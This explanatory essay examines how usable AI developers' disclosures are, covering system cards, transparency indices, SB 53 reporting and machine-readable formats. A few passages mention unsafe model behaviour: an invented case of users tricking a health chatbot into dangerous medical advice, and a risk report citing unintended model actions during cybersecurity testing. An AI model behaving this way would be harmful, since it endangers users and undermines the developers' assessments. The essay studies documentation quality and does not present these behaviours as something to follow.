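# Nominal versus usable transparency in AI developer disclosures

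## What do AI developers disclose, and when is a disclosure usable?

AI developers publish information about what their models are for, how they performed on tests, which dangers the developers looked for before release and what they found. Much of this disclosure began voluntarily, and the law now requires some of it. Researchers, journalists, customers, civil-society groups and regulators outside these companies have only the published material to rely on.

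Published information may not help outsiders much. For example, a test result may be buried in a long PDF or belong to an earlier version of the model than the one on sale. *Nominal transparency* means that information is public, whether or not outsiders can use it. *Usable transparency* means that an outsider can find the information, link it to a model and a date, extract it, compare it, and test it against evidence.

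### The documents

The oldest of the documents is the model card, which describes a trained model's intended uses, performance, data and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, after researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. That fault was discovered only once the systems were in use. The proposed card was one to two pages long and had nine sections, from model details and intended use to test results and caveats. The developer would write the card and release it with the model, for readers ranging from software engineers to people affected by the model's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues wanted those readers to be able to compare candidate models. They therefore asked for a date and a version, partly so that users could match known bugs to the right release.

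A model is often only one part of a product. The same image classifier can flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another, and a reader of the classifier's model card learns little about either system. Meta gave this reasoning in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), which introduced a pilot card for the ranking of Instagram's feed. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy*, used the same name for a scorecard that presents the results of a formal audit. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) is closer to Meta's sense, because OpenAI treated its use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as part of the system under study.

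A system card is a developer's account of a deployed AI system, including its safeguards, its safety tests and the decision to release it. Developers normally publish it at launch, for customers and researchers as well as officials. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the same kind of document is often called a "model card", and that in practice the contents of system cards and model cards overlap. When a developer updates a model or releases a close relative of it, it may write an addendum instead of a new card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed several addenda in autumn 2026, including one to the GPT-6 Astra card that covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, so anyone interested in Terra has to read both the card and the addendum.

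A safety framework contains a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. It covers many releases, and the developer revises it periodically. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework is useful to outsiders because the developer states the rules before the results come in, so a system card can report against them, as OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* did.

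A risk report assesses the danger from a developer's models at a given date. The model summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) refer to its August 2026 risk report, in which the company raised its estimate of the risk that its models act in unintended ways from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity testing had left it less certain. Anthropic relied on that report again when it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. A customer who wants to follow the reasoning about either model needs both the risk report and the system card.

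California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law available in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives "transparency report" an exact meaning. A developer must publish one before or while it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report need only include the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, the company's website and a way to contact it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and outside evaluators' part in them. Developers may put all of this in a system card, so someone searching for a "transparency report" may find no document with that name. On OpenAI's site, the phrase refers instead to reports on data requests, content moderation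 and child safety.

An incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system. Under SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If someone's life is in imminent danger, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the public-records law, and the Office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027. The public therefore has to rely on collections such as the AI Incident Database, whose editors group articles by different authors about the same incident under one entry, with links to archived copies.

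### Why publishing more need not inform more

The distinction between nominal and usable transparency comes from the study of government. David Heald, who writes on public finance, listed "nominal versus effective" among three contrasts in his 2006 chapter *Varieties of Transparency*. Heald (2022) expanded on this in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, describing nominal transparency as apparent compliance with laws and standards that does not reach its audience because something prevents understanding. Effective transparency requires an audience able to access, understand and use the information.

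Heald argued that more disclosure can leave people no better informed. The volume can overwhelm readers, and he suspected that a government might overload them on purpose to make a transparency law ineffective. Organisations under scrutiny also learn to report in the ways scorers approve of, so a rising score may reflect practice at being scored. The same caution applies to the indices that now rate AI developers. Heald drew nominal and effective transparency as two curves that rise together at first, until effective transparency peaks and falls while nominal transparency keeps rising. He called the gap between them the "transparency illusion".

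Heald's curves are a sketch not based on measurements, but he had a British case in mind. Britain scores well in international rankings of fiscal transparency. By Heald's account, its Treasury maintained for more than 25 years that it used public-private partnerships because they gave better value for money than ordinary procurement. In May 2018 the chief executive of the civil service told a parliamentary committee that the key motivation was to keep the liabilities off the government's balance sheet. Someone who read every published page of the official accounts could still have misunderstood why the government used these partnerships.

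Research on other disclosure policies supports the same conclusion. *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of eighteen policies in the United States and elsewhere, found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. In *The Transparency Game*, Vakarelov and Rogerson (2019) used a game model to ask when a government can appear transparent without being so. Of the theories of communication they considered, only the one that made access to information the foundation of transparency made this pretence difficult.

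For AI documents, usable transparency includes a test of claims against evidence, which Heald's definition leaves implicit. The developer usually writes the card and runs many of the tests in it, so a reader who has found and understood a number may still have only the developer's word for it.

### Five tests and one sentence

Suppose that a developer announces: "the model refuses 98% of harmful requests". The sentence is invented, but developers do publish figures of this kind. Five questions decide whether an outsider can use it:

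1. Can an outsider find the statement?
2. Can an outsider tie it to a particular model and date?
3. Can an outsider extract it?
4. Can an outsider compare it across developers and over time?
5. Can an outsider test it against evidence?

A journalist may find a sentence from a developer's disclosure in a news story that gives no document title, section number or link. The original could be in a system card, an addendum, a summary page or a blog post. A section reference would make it easier to find, and is simple to add. Anthropic does this for many of the results in its online summaries, giving the number of the system-card section that holds the full account. Without such a reference, a journalist who searches for a figure and doesn't find it can't easily tell whether the developer published it elsewhere or never ran the test.

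The phrase "the model" can also be ambiguous, because developers sell successive snapshots, or fixed states of a model, under one name. Reports use inconsistent names too. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found that a single model might appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" depending on who was reporting. OpenAI's GPT-4 card covered two versions, an early one with minimal safety measures and the one it launched, and its discussion of risks often referred to the early one. Someone who copied a finding from that card without noting the version could attribute it to the wrong model. The 98% figure is likewise given without a snapshot or test date, and nobody can tell whether the company tested the model alone or the product with its filters switched on.

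Extracting the statement means turning it into a record, such as one row of a spreadsheet, without guessing. The invented sentence supplies only one entry, the percentage. It omits the number of requests, the number of times each one ran, and the treatment of partial answers. By comparison, Anthropic's result for Claude Haiku 5.5 working as a coding agent gives the number of harmful requests (61), the number of runs of each (ten), and the percentage refused (84.3%). A person can type that into a spreadsheet in a minute, but doing the same for forty models is harder, particularly where a figure appears only as a bar in a chart.

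Comparing two models' refusal rates requires knowing how many requests each was tested on. Suppose one company reports a 98% refusal rate and a rival reports 96%, and assume for now that both drew their requests at random from the same pool. If the 98% came from 50 requests, the model refused 49 of them, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to nearly 100%, so the rival's model may have an equally high refusal rate. If it came from 5,000 requests, the interval narrows to between 97.6% and 98.4%, and the rival's model, if tested on as many requests, almost certainly has a lower refusal rate.

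In practice, the requests will differ between tests, and that can matter far more than sampling error. Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of harmful tasks when it had control of a computer, close to its rate for coding, yet responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections in a single-message test. A general statement about harmful requests could refer to any of these results. A model that refuses everything would score 100%, so a refusal rate also needs to be reported alongside the rate for legitimate requests.

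The missing details are the name of the test, the part of it the developer used and the scoring rule. Reuel and colleagues built a reporting tool that attaches these details to every score. In their example, a claimed GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks, refers to accuracy on one subset, MATH-500, as presented by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

When a developer stops reporting something, readers can no longer compare its models on that point over time. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of Meta's LLaMA models. The first model card listed the percentage of training data from each source, while the LLaMA 2 card mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA complained that such differences make it hard to distinguish obfuscation from unknowns.

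Finally, to check the 98%, an outsider would need the requests or a fair sample of them, the model's answers, the instructions to whoever judged those answers, and the settings under which the model ran. In a collection of more than 100,000 published results, Reuel and colleagues found that at least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path. A developer may have good reason to withhold some of the material, because a list of dangerous requests is itself a hazard. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) suggests that the public document should then identify what the developer is withholding, why, and who may see it. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the missing evidence is restricted or does not exist.

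A usable version of the sentence would be longer and might read: "On 3 June 2026, we tested the June snapshot of the model without product filters. It refused 490 of 500 requests in version 2 of our public misuse test, with one attempt per request. The answers and grading instructions are in the attached file."

### Truth and completeness

That longer sentence could still be false. The developer might have miscounted, graded generously or lied, and a tidy table with every field filled in would look the same either way. A rambling PDF with inconsistent headings, meanwhile, can be accurate throughout. Pressure to publish can even make people less candid. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that people who know their words will become public may "massage the truth" or retreat into bland and evasive statements. A usable disclosure gives readers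 a better chance of catching an error, because an outsider with the 500 answers can recount the refusals.

A usable disclosure can still be incomplete. A developer could document one favorable test thoroughly and leave out four that went badly, and an outsider could use everything disclosed without learning of the omission. A smaller developer's transparency report under SB 53 could be easy to find, date, copy and compare but contain no test results, because the law does not require smaller developers to include any. OpenAI's GPT-4 card is nearly the reverse. It is long and mostly prose, and OpenAI stated in it that the card was not comprehensive and that its examples were cherry-picked. Those admissions help a careful reader but are difficult to record in a spreadsheet.

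## Can an outsider find the same facts in different developers' documents?

A person who wants to compare several models on one point, such as how often they refuse harmful requests, has to find it in each developer's documents, some of which are very long. In April 2026 Anthropic published system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 nine days apart. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) gives their lengths as 244 and 232 pages. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also gave 232 pages for the Opus 4.7 card, which he needed several posts to review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is longer still. The version revised on 25 June ends on page 317, while Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive entry for the same card, lists the PDF as 319 pages. These are all Anthropic cards, and other developers' may be shorter.

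The Fable 5 card has a seven-page table of contents, which helps a reader find the refusal rates on page 70 for single messages, page 72 for longer conversations, page 87 for coding and page 88 for tasks in which the model controls a computer. The assessment of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, fills 119 pages, but Anthropic covers training data in less than a page, as "a proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets and synthetic data. A card's length is therefore a poor guide to whether it contains a particular fact. Until the June revision, this card also contradicted itself, with alignment risk rated "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in section 2.4.

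Other facts are not in the card at all. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what 13 developers publish about the effects of their models after release. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), two people reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for the report, an average of more than eleven per developer, to assess four practices, including sharing usage information and reporting incidents.

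### Different headings for the same information

In an early large study, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports that the sections developers completed least often in that study included environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Such counts show where the gaps are, but two developers may complete the same section with quite different facts.

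Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documentation of five leading models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. They sorted the names by subject with fuzzy matching, which groups similar but not identical text. Information about usage appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. A program that searches for a section called "Intended use" will miss a card whose developer put the same information under "Applications".

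The figure of 97 may overstate the problem. A heading that contains the word "usage" can introduce a list of approved purposes in one card and a code sample for running the model in another, and these are different facts that should have different names. But a program that collects the information still has to tell the two apart.

Mamirov and colleagues also sorted the contents of the 100 cards into 11 categories and marked each category as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, which concerns how a model arrives at its outputs.

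The high figure for evaluation is hard to reconcile with Liang and colleagues' finding that developers often left that section incomplete. Differences between the samples may explain this. Liang's 32,111 cards probably include many for obscure models whose developers wrote almost nothing, whereas Mamirov and colleagues describe their hundred only as diverse in model type, size and use.

### What an auditor finds by following links

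An empty section in a model card may mean only that the developer put the information elsewhere. Xu and colleagues measured how much difference this makes for 26 code-generation models from 10 publishers on Hugging Face. They looked for evidence on 20 aspects of "ethical sourcing", such as whether people consented to the use of their code, how much data workers earned and what emissions training caused.

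For each document and aspect, a language model answered five increasingly strict yes-or-no questions. The first was whether the document mentions the aspect, and the last was whether it provides something a reader can check, such as a link or a quotable figure. The score was the number of yeses before the first no. For example, the StarCoder technical paper scored 5 for fair wages because it states an hourly pay rate of $7.30.

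The model cards alone averaged 1.77 out of 5. The average rose to 2.58 when Xu and colleagues added documents from the same publisher that each card links to in its metadata, the structured fields that software can read. Adding the publisher's documents linked only in the card's text raised it to 2.71, and adding documents by other organisations raised it to 2.82. The share of cases with no evidence fell from 55% to 34%.

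Xu and colleagues took the highest score that any document in the set achieved, so adding a document could not lower the average. Most of the gain came from the metadata links, which a program can follow without interpreting prose.

Technical papers held the strongest evidence, averaging 2.47, against 1.77 for model cards and 1.58 for dataset cards. None of the 26 model cards includes Hugging Face's metadata field for carbon emissions. On emissions, the papers averaged 1.88 and the cards 0.19. This gap can also cause errors in software. One existing tool that builds inventories from model cards listed energy consumption as missing for a version of OLMo 2, although the model's developers reported 131 megawatt-hours in their technical paper.

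Even with every linked document included, 85% of the models had no evidence on working conditions. For Kimi K2.7 Code, the linked documents added no evidence on any aspect.

An auditor who reads only the cards can also get a trend backwards. Xu and colleagues compared successive releases in the same model family and counted the large changes in disclosure. Using the cards alone, they found 14 declines and 7 improvements. When they included the linked documents, they found 7 declines and 16 improvements, although two of those improvements were based on a paper about a different model.

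Following links risks that kind of error. StarCoder2-15B received full marks for emissions from a paper that contains figures only for the two smaller versions of the model. The documents for Code Llama 34B disagree. Its model card gives 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training nine models, while the technical paper, which Meta updated after a later release, gives 228.55 tonnes for twelve. Someone who finds only one document has no reason to suspect that the other total exists. The mismatches matter mainly to readers interested in a particular model, since removing them changed the overall averages by at most 0.03.

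Xu and colleagues checked the language model's scores against those of two annotators who did not see its answers. The annotators scored a sample of 230 document-aspect pairs, and the model gave exactly the same score 76% of the time, after weighting for how the sample was drawn. On 80 pairs that both annotators scored independently, they agreed with each other 79% of the time and the model agreed with them 69% of the time. This agreement is high enough to trust the averages, but a single score could easily be off by a point.

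The sample includes only models with pages on Hugging Face, where the metadata fields exist. For a closed model whose system card is a PDF, an auditor would have to search for related documents by hand.

### Thirteen companies and 100 indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies instead of individual documents. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build products on.) Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to give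 an initial response to its draft scores.

The results show which facts an outsider can hope to find for every company, and which for hardly any.

| Fact | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| A change log for the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Who supplied the computing power | 9 |
| The level of risk the company treats as unacceptable | 7 |
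| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| How well the model's safeguards work | 3 |
| Computing power used in the final training run | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that commercial incentives explain part of this pattern. Good capability results help sell a model, while a published risk may expose the company to lawsuits. Copyright litigation discourages companies from describing their training data. But incentives can't explain all of it, because IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on what goes into a model, and Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none.

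Two companies can also disclose the same fact in ways that are hard to compare. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed what their models cost to build. IBM estimated $10 million for Granite 3 8B and divided it into data processing, experiments to choose settings, the final pretraining run, and later training. Writer reported $7–8 million, with $6 million for computing and about $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues interpret these figures to mean that IBM spent 40% of the total on data and Writer spent nothing on it, but Writer may have counted its data costs under another heading.

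The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the Index also changed a good deal, so the drop alone doesn't show that companies became much more secretive. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while the team adapted 36 from old ones and added 55. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, however broad, and now has to list those it specifically trained the model to have.

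The group of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the Index and scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall, although the 2024 average also includes five companies that the team did not score in 2025. Some of the decline was a real drop in disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

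The evidence also differs in who prepared it. In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports for the Index. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that helps run the project, reports in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that only 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to do so, down from 74%. Seven companies submitted reports, and the team compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI, from public material. Based on the published scores, the companies that submitted reports averaged about 54 and the others about 25.

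Companies with more to disclose may have been more willing to take part, which would produce a gap even if the two methods were equally good. But a company that writes its own report can also publish new facts in it, as companies did for an average of 16.6 indicators in 2024. Researchers working from public documents can't add new facts and may overlook published ones.

Wan and colleagues have some evidence of how much they overlooked, because they gave an AI agent the same search task for the six companies that had not submitted reports. For each company, the agent found more relevant information than the researchers on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and less on 8. The researchers were specialists who had spent weeks searching, so a journalist with only an afternoon would presumably miss far more. The agent did best with facts scattered across many pages, while the researchers did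 best with facts that required a close reading of a few long documents. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, and the team had to check everything it found.

### Why xAI scores 14 in one study and about 80 in another

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, shared last place in the 2025 Index with 14 points out of 100. In the Atlas, which appeared in the same month, it was among the best, at about 80%.

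The Atlas score comes from an automated pipeline. For each item on a list, the pipeline searches the web for documentation and passes the results to three language models, which each label the information detailed, mentioned or absent. The pipeline uses the majority label. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models this way for less than $3 in total. They refer to 23 items in their text, but their table contains 36, so it is unclear which items the pipeline scored. They also write that they validated it on several types of model, which shows that it can process varied documents. Their description of the method includes no comparison with human coders like the one Xu and colleagues made.

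| | Atlas | Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the xAI score covers | The xAI models among the 50 | Grok 3 |
| Evidence | Results of automated web searches | xAI's own publications, found by researchers and an AI agent |
| Who decides | Three language models, by majority | Two researchers, after which xAI could respond |
| Share of the score for risks, safety tests and safeguards | 49% | 15% |
| Share for training data and computing resources | 20% | 29% |

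The weights help to explain why Anthropic scored about 80% in the Atlas but 46 in the Index. (Wan and colleagues give 43 in one passage, but only 46 fits their published average.) A developer could score 80% in the Atlas without revealing anything about its data, hardware, software or energy use, if it documented everything else in detail. In the Index, Anthropic satisfied most of the indicators on risks and safeguards, and none on computing power or the properties of its data.

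The weights can't be the main reason xAI's two scores differ. Wan and colleagues awarded Grok 3 no points for disclosing risks or for the safeguards built into the model. Its 14 points came mostly from usage policies and basic release information, so giving safety more weight would lower its score. In the Atlas, critical risks and safety evaluation make up 45 points, so a developer that disclosed nothing on either could score at most 55. To score about 80, xAI must have earned at least 25 of those 45 points. The two studies therefore credited xAI with very different amounts of safety information.

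Part of that difference may reflect a real change between models. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1 and said it concentrates on refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use risks (those from knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses). The Index covers Grok 3, xAI's flagship model in May 2025. If xAI began publishing safety tests between the two models, both scores could fairly describe the documents they were based on.

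The studies also have different criteria. In the Index, a company earns the point for risk evaluation only if it tested the model before release and published the results at release. To earn the point for reproducible tests, it must also have published the code and prompts. The Atlas's three labels have no such conditions, so a specific account of a test can count as detailed no matter when it was published.

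Finally, the Atlas pipeline may have credited xAI for the wrong material. A web search for safety tests of one Grok model can return a page about another. Xu and colleagues found evidence attached to the wrong model even when they followed only the links in the model cards, and Wan and colleagues had to discard irrelevant material their agent collected. Without a human check, nobody knows how often this happened in the Atlas. The change of model seems the most likely main cause of the gap, but confirming that would require scoring the same Grok model by both methods and comparing the results item by item.

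### What a single score can support

Under the same scoring rules, a developer's rank can change depending on which documents are read. When Xu and colleagues read only model cards, IBM's Granite models ranked sixth of the ten model families. When they included every linked document, Granite ranked first, largely because of dataset cards written by other organisations. A citation of either rank is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which documents the rank covers.

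Reading more of the documentation may bring scores from different assessments closer together. Xu and colleagues compared their results with the 2024 Index for the six developers that appear in both. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means unrelated rankings, the correlation was 0.26 for model cards alone and 0.66 with all the linked documents, though six developers are too few for a firm conclusion.

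Companies can also raise their scores by taking part in the scoring. During the response period for the 2025 Index, companies on average clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. Outsiders benefit when a company publishes something new to earn a point. But a company that scores ten points higher than a rival may only have had more staff to answer the researchers' emails. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy.

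A total score is least useful to someone who needs one particular fact. A school choosing a chatbot may care most about child safety, which is worth 4 points out of 100 in the Atlas, so a developer could score 96% without publishing anything on the subject. Results for single items are more informative. Across the 50 models, Mamirov and colleagues found that developers lost 116 of a possible 200 points for missing or thin information on child safety, and 148 of 200 on deceptive behaviour. For the Index, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) brings together the reports on all 13 companies, so the school could look up what each one disclosed about risk tests.

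## What does machine-readable documentation add to a PDF?

A school choosing a chatbot can read 13 company reports, but comparing 50 models on several points is better done with software. Software has trouble with documents laid out for human readers. *Machine-readable* documentation is structured so that software can extract each fact without interpreting prose or page layout. It normally follows a *schema*, an agreed list of fields with their meanings, formats and permitted values.

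A PDF with searchable text does not meet this definition. A program can find every "98%" in it, but it must infer from the surrounding words whether the figure is a refusal rate, a confidence level or a share of the training data.

### From a page to a record

A PDF typically stores characters and their positions on the page, so software that reads one must first reconstruct the lines, columns and reading order. Small errors can change a fact. If 22.33 has a superscript 4 after it for a footnote, careless extraction gives 22.334. Long strings can also break. Anthropic (2026) issued the Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 system card as a PDF, and one appendix lists patterns for the web addresses that Anthropic blocked during a test. In a volunteer's web page copy of the text, three of these patterns are split across two lines. A program that reads one pattern per line would treat "-for-ai",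 the end of one of them, as a separate pattern.

Software extracting data from a PDF table must match each number with its row and column headings, and the unit may appear only in the caption. A bar chart may have numbers only on its axis, in which case the software has to estimate each value from the height of the bar.

Each number then needs a field name and a unit. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Testers calculate it by dividing the model's total prediction error by the length of the text and raising *e* to the power of the result, but they measure length in different ways. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared two testing programs on the model Llama-2-7B. One divided by the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and gave 5.47. The other divided by the number of words and gave 8.79.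 The total error was the same, so a spreadsheet that listed both results under "perplexity" would suggest a difference in performance that does not exist.

Models also need consistent identifiers. Batzner and colleagues wrote converters that turn the logs of common testing programs into records. One converter can replace the name "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" with "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", because the log also identifies the exact snapshot. Their own collection still lists 610 results under "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and another 604 under "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", so a search for one spelling would miss about half of them.

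Finally, developers who fill in the same field must mean the same thing by it. A shared vocabulary gives each term one definition and one identifier, so software can recognise a "risk source" or an "intended purpose" in documents from different companies.

Some programs already perform most of these steps. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025) describes one that documents benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. It converts a benchmark's research paper from PDF to plain text with simple formatting marks, adds metadata from Hugging Face, splits the draft documentation into short statements, checks them, and saves the result as structured data.

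### One result, written twice

Suppose that a system card contains this invented sentence: "On 3 June 2026, the June snapshot of Model A refused 490 of the 500 requests in version 2 of our public misuse test." The same result could look like this as a record:

```json
{
  "model_id": "examplelab/model-a",
  "snapshot": "model-a-2026-06-01",
  "product_filters": false,
  "benchmark": "Public Misuse Test",
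  "benchmark_version": "2",
  "metric": "refusal_rate",
  "lower_is_better": false,
  "sample_size": 500,
  "score": 0.98,
  "confidence_interval_95": [0.964, 0.989],
  "test_date": "2026-06-03",
  "tested_by": "developer",
  "source": "Model A system card, section 4.2"
}
```

The record is in JSON, a common text format that pairs each field with a value. Its author could calculate the confidence interval from the counts by treating the 500 requests as a random sample. The sentence doesn't include the exact snapshot or the state of the product filters. The developer could add both in seconds, but an outsider might have no way to learn them.

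Suppose someone has 50 such records, one per model, and wants to know which models refused more than 95% of the requests in version 2 of this test, even at the bottom of the confidence interval. They only want results from tests run by someone other than the developer on at least 500 requests. A short database query would find these models immediately. Model A clears the 95% threshold but is excluded because its developer ran the test. To answer the same question from 50 PDFs, a person would have to find the snapshot, test, version, score, sample size and tester for each model. Collecting these 300 facts amounts to building the records. The query would skip any model with a blank sample size, but a second query could list those models, whereas the same omission is easy to overlook in a 200-page document.

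Batzner and colleagues have built a database of this kind. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, gathered from 31 reporting formats. It includes two scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The testers used different software, and the database records this with the scores so that a user can see why they differ.

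### The main formats

Many developers already fill in a few structured fields on Hugging Face, where a model card can begin with metadata such as the licence, languages, training datasets and the base model the developer started from. People searching for a model can filter by these fields. The rest of the card is free text. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the site's models had a card, with a median length of about 238 words.

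Security teams have used structured documentation for longer. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so when someone finds a flaw in one, a company can search its lists for every product that contains it. Two formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models, datasets and licences. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free tool from the security organisation OWASP that produces a CycloneDX record from a model's Hugging Face page.

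*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposes a format that, unlike the previous two, focuses on legal compliance. It is based on the European Commission's draft of the EU AI Act. An AI Card describes one use of a system, including its purpose, context and risks. It has a summary for people and a machine-readable version, which uses published vocabularies for AI risks and data privacy. The paper's worked example is a system that supervises students during exams. Buyers could use the cards to compare products, and auditors could use them to check compliance.

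In *Compliance Cards*, Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) went further towards automation. The supplier of each dataset or model fills in its own card, mostly with yes-or-no answers, and a program applies if-then rules to predict whether the combined system complies with the Act. Marino and colleagues designed the fields to fit into Hugging Face's metadata. Part of their motivation was the time and money that reviews take. An official EU estimate for reviewing the documents of one type of AI system was one to two and a half days and €3,000 to €7,500. The program takes the suppliers' answers as given, so it can't detect a false one.

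Software companies also need to know which known problems a new version fixes. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, proposes a Hazard-Aware System Card for this. Each hazard gets an identifier, like the CVE numbers that security specialists give software flaws. In their invented example, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer labels the problem ASH-2025-0142, strengthens the safeguards and lists the fix in version 1.3 of the card. A customer's software could then check for the fix or block any release with an unresolved hazard. However, no central body assigns the identifiers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that each company issue its own for now, but acknowledge that this could cause overlapping numbers and confusion.

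Every Eval Ever is narrower than these and more detailed. It covers only test results, with fields for the source, the model, the settings and the scores. An optional second file can hold every prompt and answer. Batzner and colleagues reran some public tests and compared the answers one by one. They found that several zero scores for a model called Pythia came from empty responses in the official data, while their own runs of the model produced text.

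| Format | Subject of one record | A question it could answer | Main intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face metadata | A model | Which models have a licence that allows commercial use? | Software developers |
| AI bill of materials (SPDX, CycloneDX) | A model or product and its components | Which of our products contain this model? | Security and purchasing teams |
| AI Cards | One use of an AI system | Which exam-supervision systems list bias as a risk? | Buyers and auditors |
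| Hazard-Aware System Card | A version of a deployed system | Does our version include the fix for ASH-2025-0142? | Business customers |
| Every Eval Ever | A test run | Which of this model's scores come from independent testers? | Researchers |

### Who publishes structured files?

Frontier developers still write their system cards mainly for human readers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues observed in 2025 that most cards were PDFs or web pages and that very few had a structured schema. Anthropic issued the Claude Sonnet 5 card as a PDF in June 2026, and its Transparency Hub summarises test results in prose. OpenAI publishes its GPT-5.5 card as both a web page and a PDF. The web page (OpenAI, 2026) includes a note that the company added information about safeguards on 24 April, but the PDF's introduction does not.

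Companies that let others download their models do somewhat better, because they usually publish on Hugging Face and fill in some of its metadata. Among the 97,940 bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues generated, the 269 most complete came largely from model families by Meta, Google, Alibaba, IBM and Microsoft. Many of these were for modified copies that other people had uploaded, so the companies were not solely responsible for how complete they were.

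The leading developers show little sign of using a shared schema for test results. About 71% of the results in the Every Eval Ever database came through alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, and 12% through Hugging Face. Google DeepMind is the listed source of 108 of the roughly 230,000 results, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is listed as a source. Those 108 results may not come from structured files supplied by Google DeepMind, since contributors can also copy results from public rankings.

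That leaves the conversion to outsiders. The volunteer's web version of the Fable 5 card runs to about 517,000 characters, including the tables and footnotes. Readers can search it in a browser and link to it more easily than to a page of a PDF. But its latest changelog entry is from 11 June, and Anthropic revised the card again on 25 June, so the copy still has the contradictory alignment risk ratings that Anthropic has since corrected. Anyone maintaining such a copy has to repeat some of the work after each revision.

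Another volunteer project, the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card Wiki*, turned a 244-page card into 55 linked pages with 162 figures. The conversion took two and a half hours with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran several copies of the model in parallel and had them check the work. The pages are summaries and the figures are images, so comparing the card's results with another developer's would require more extraction.

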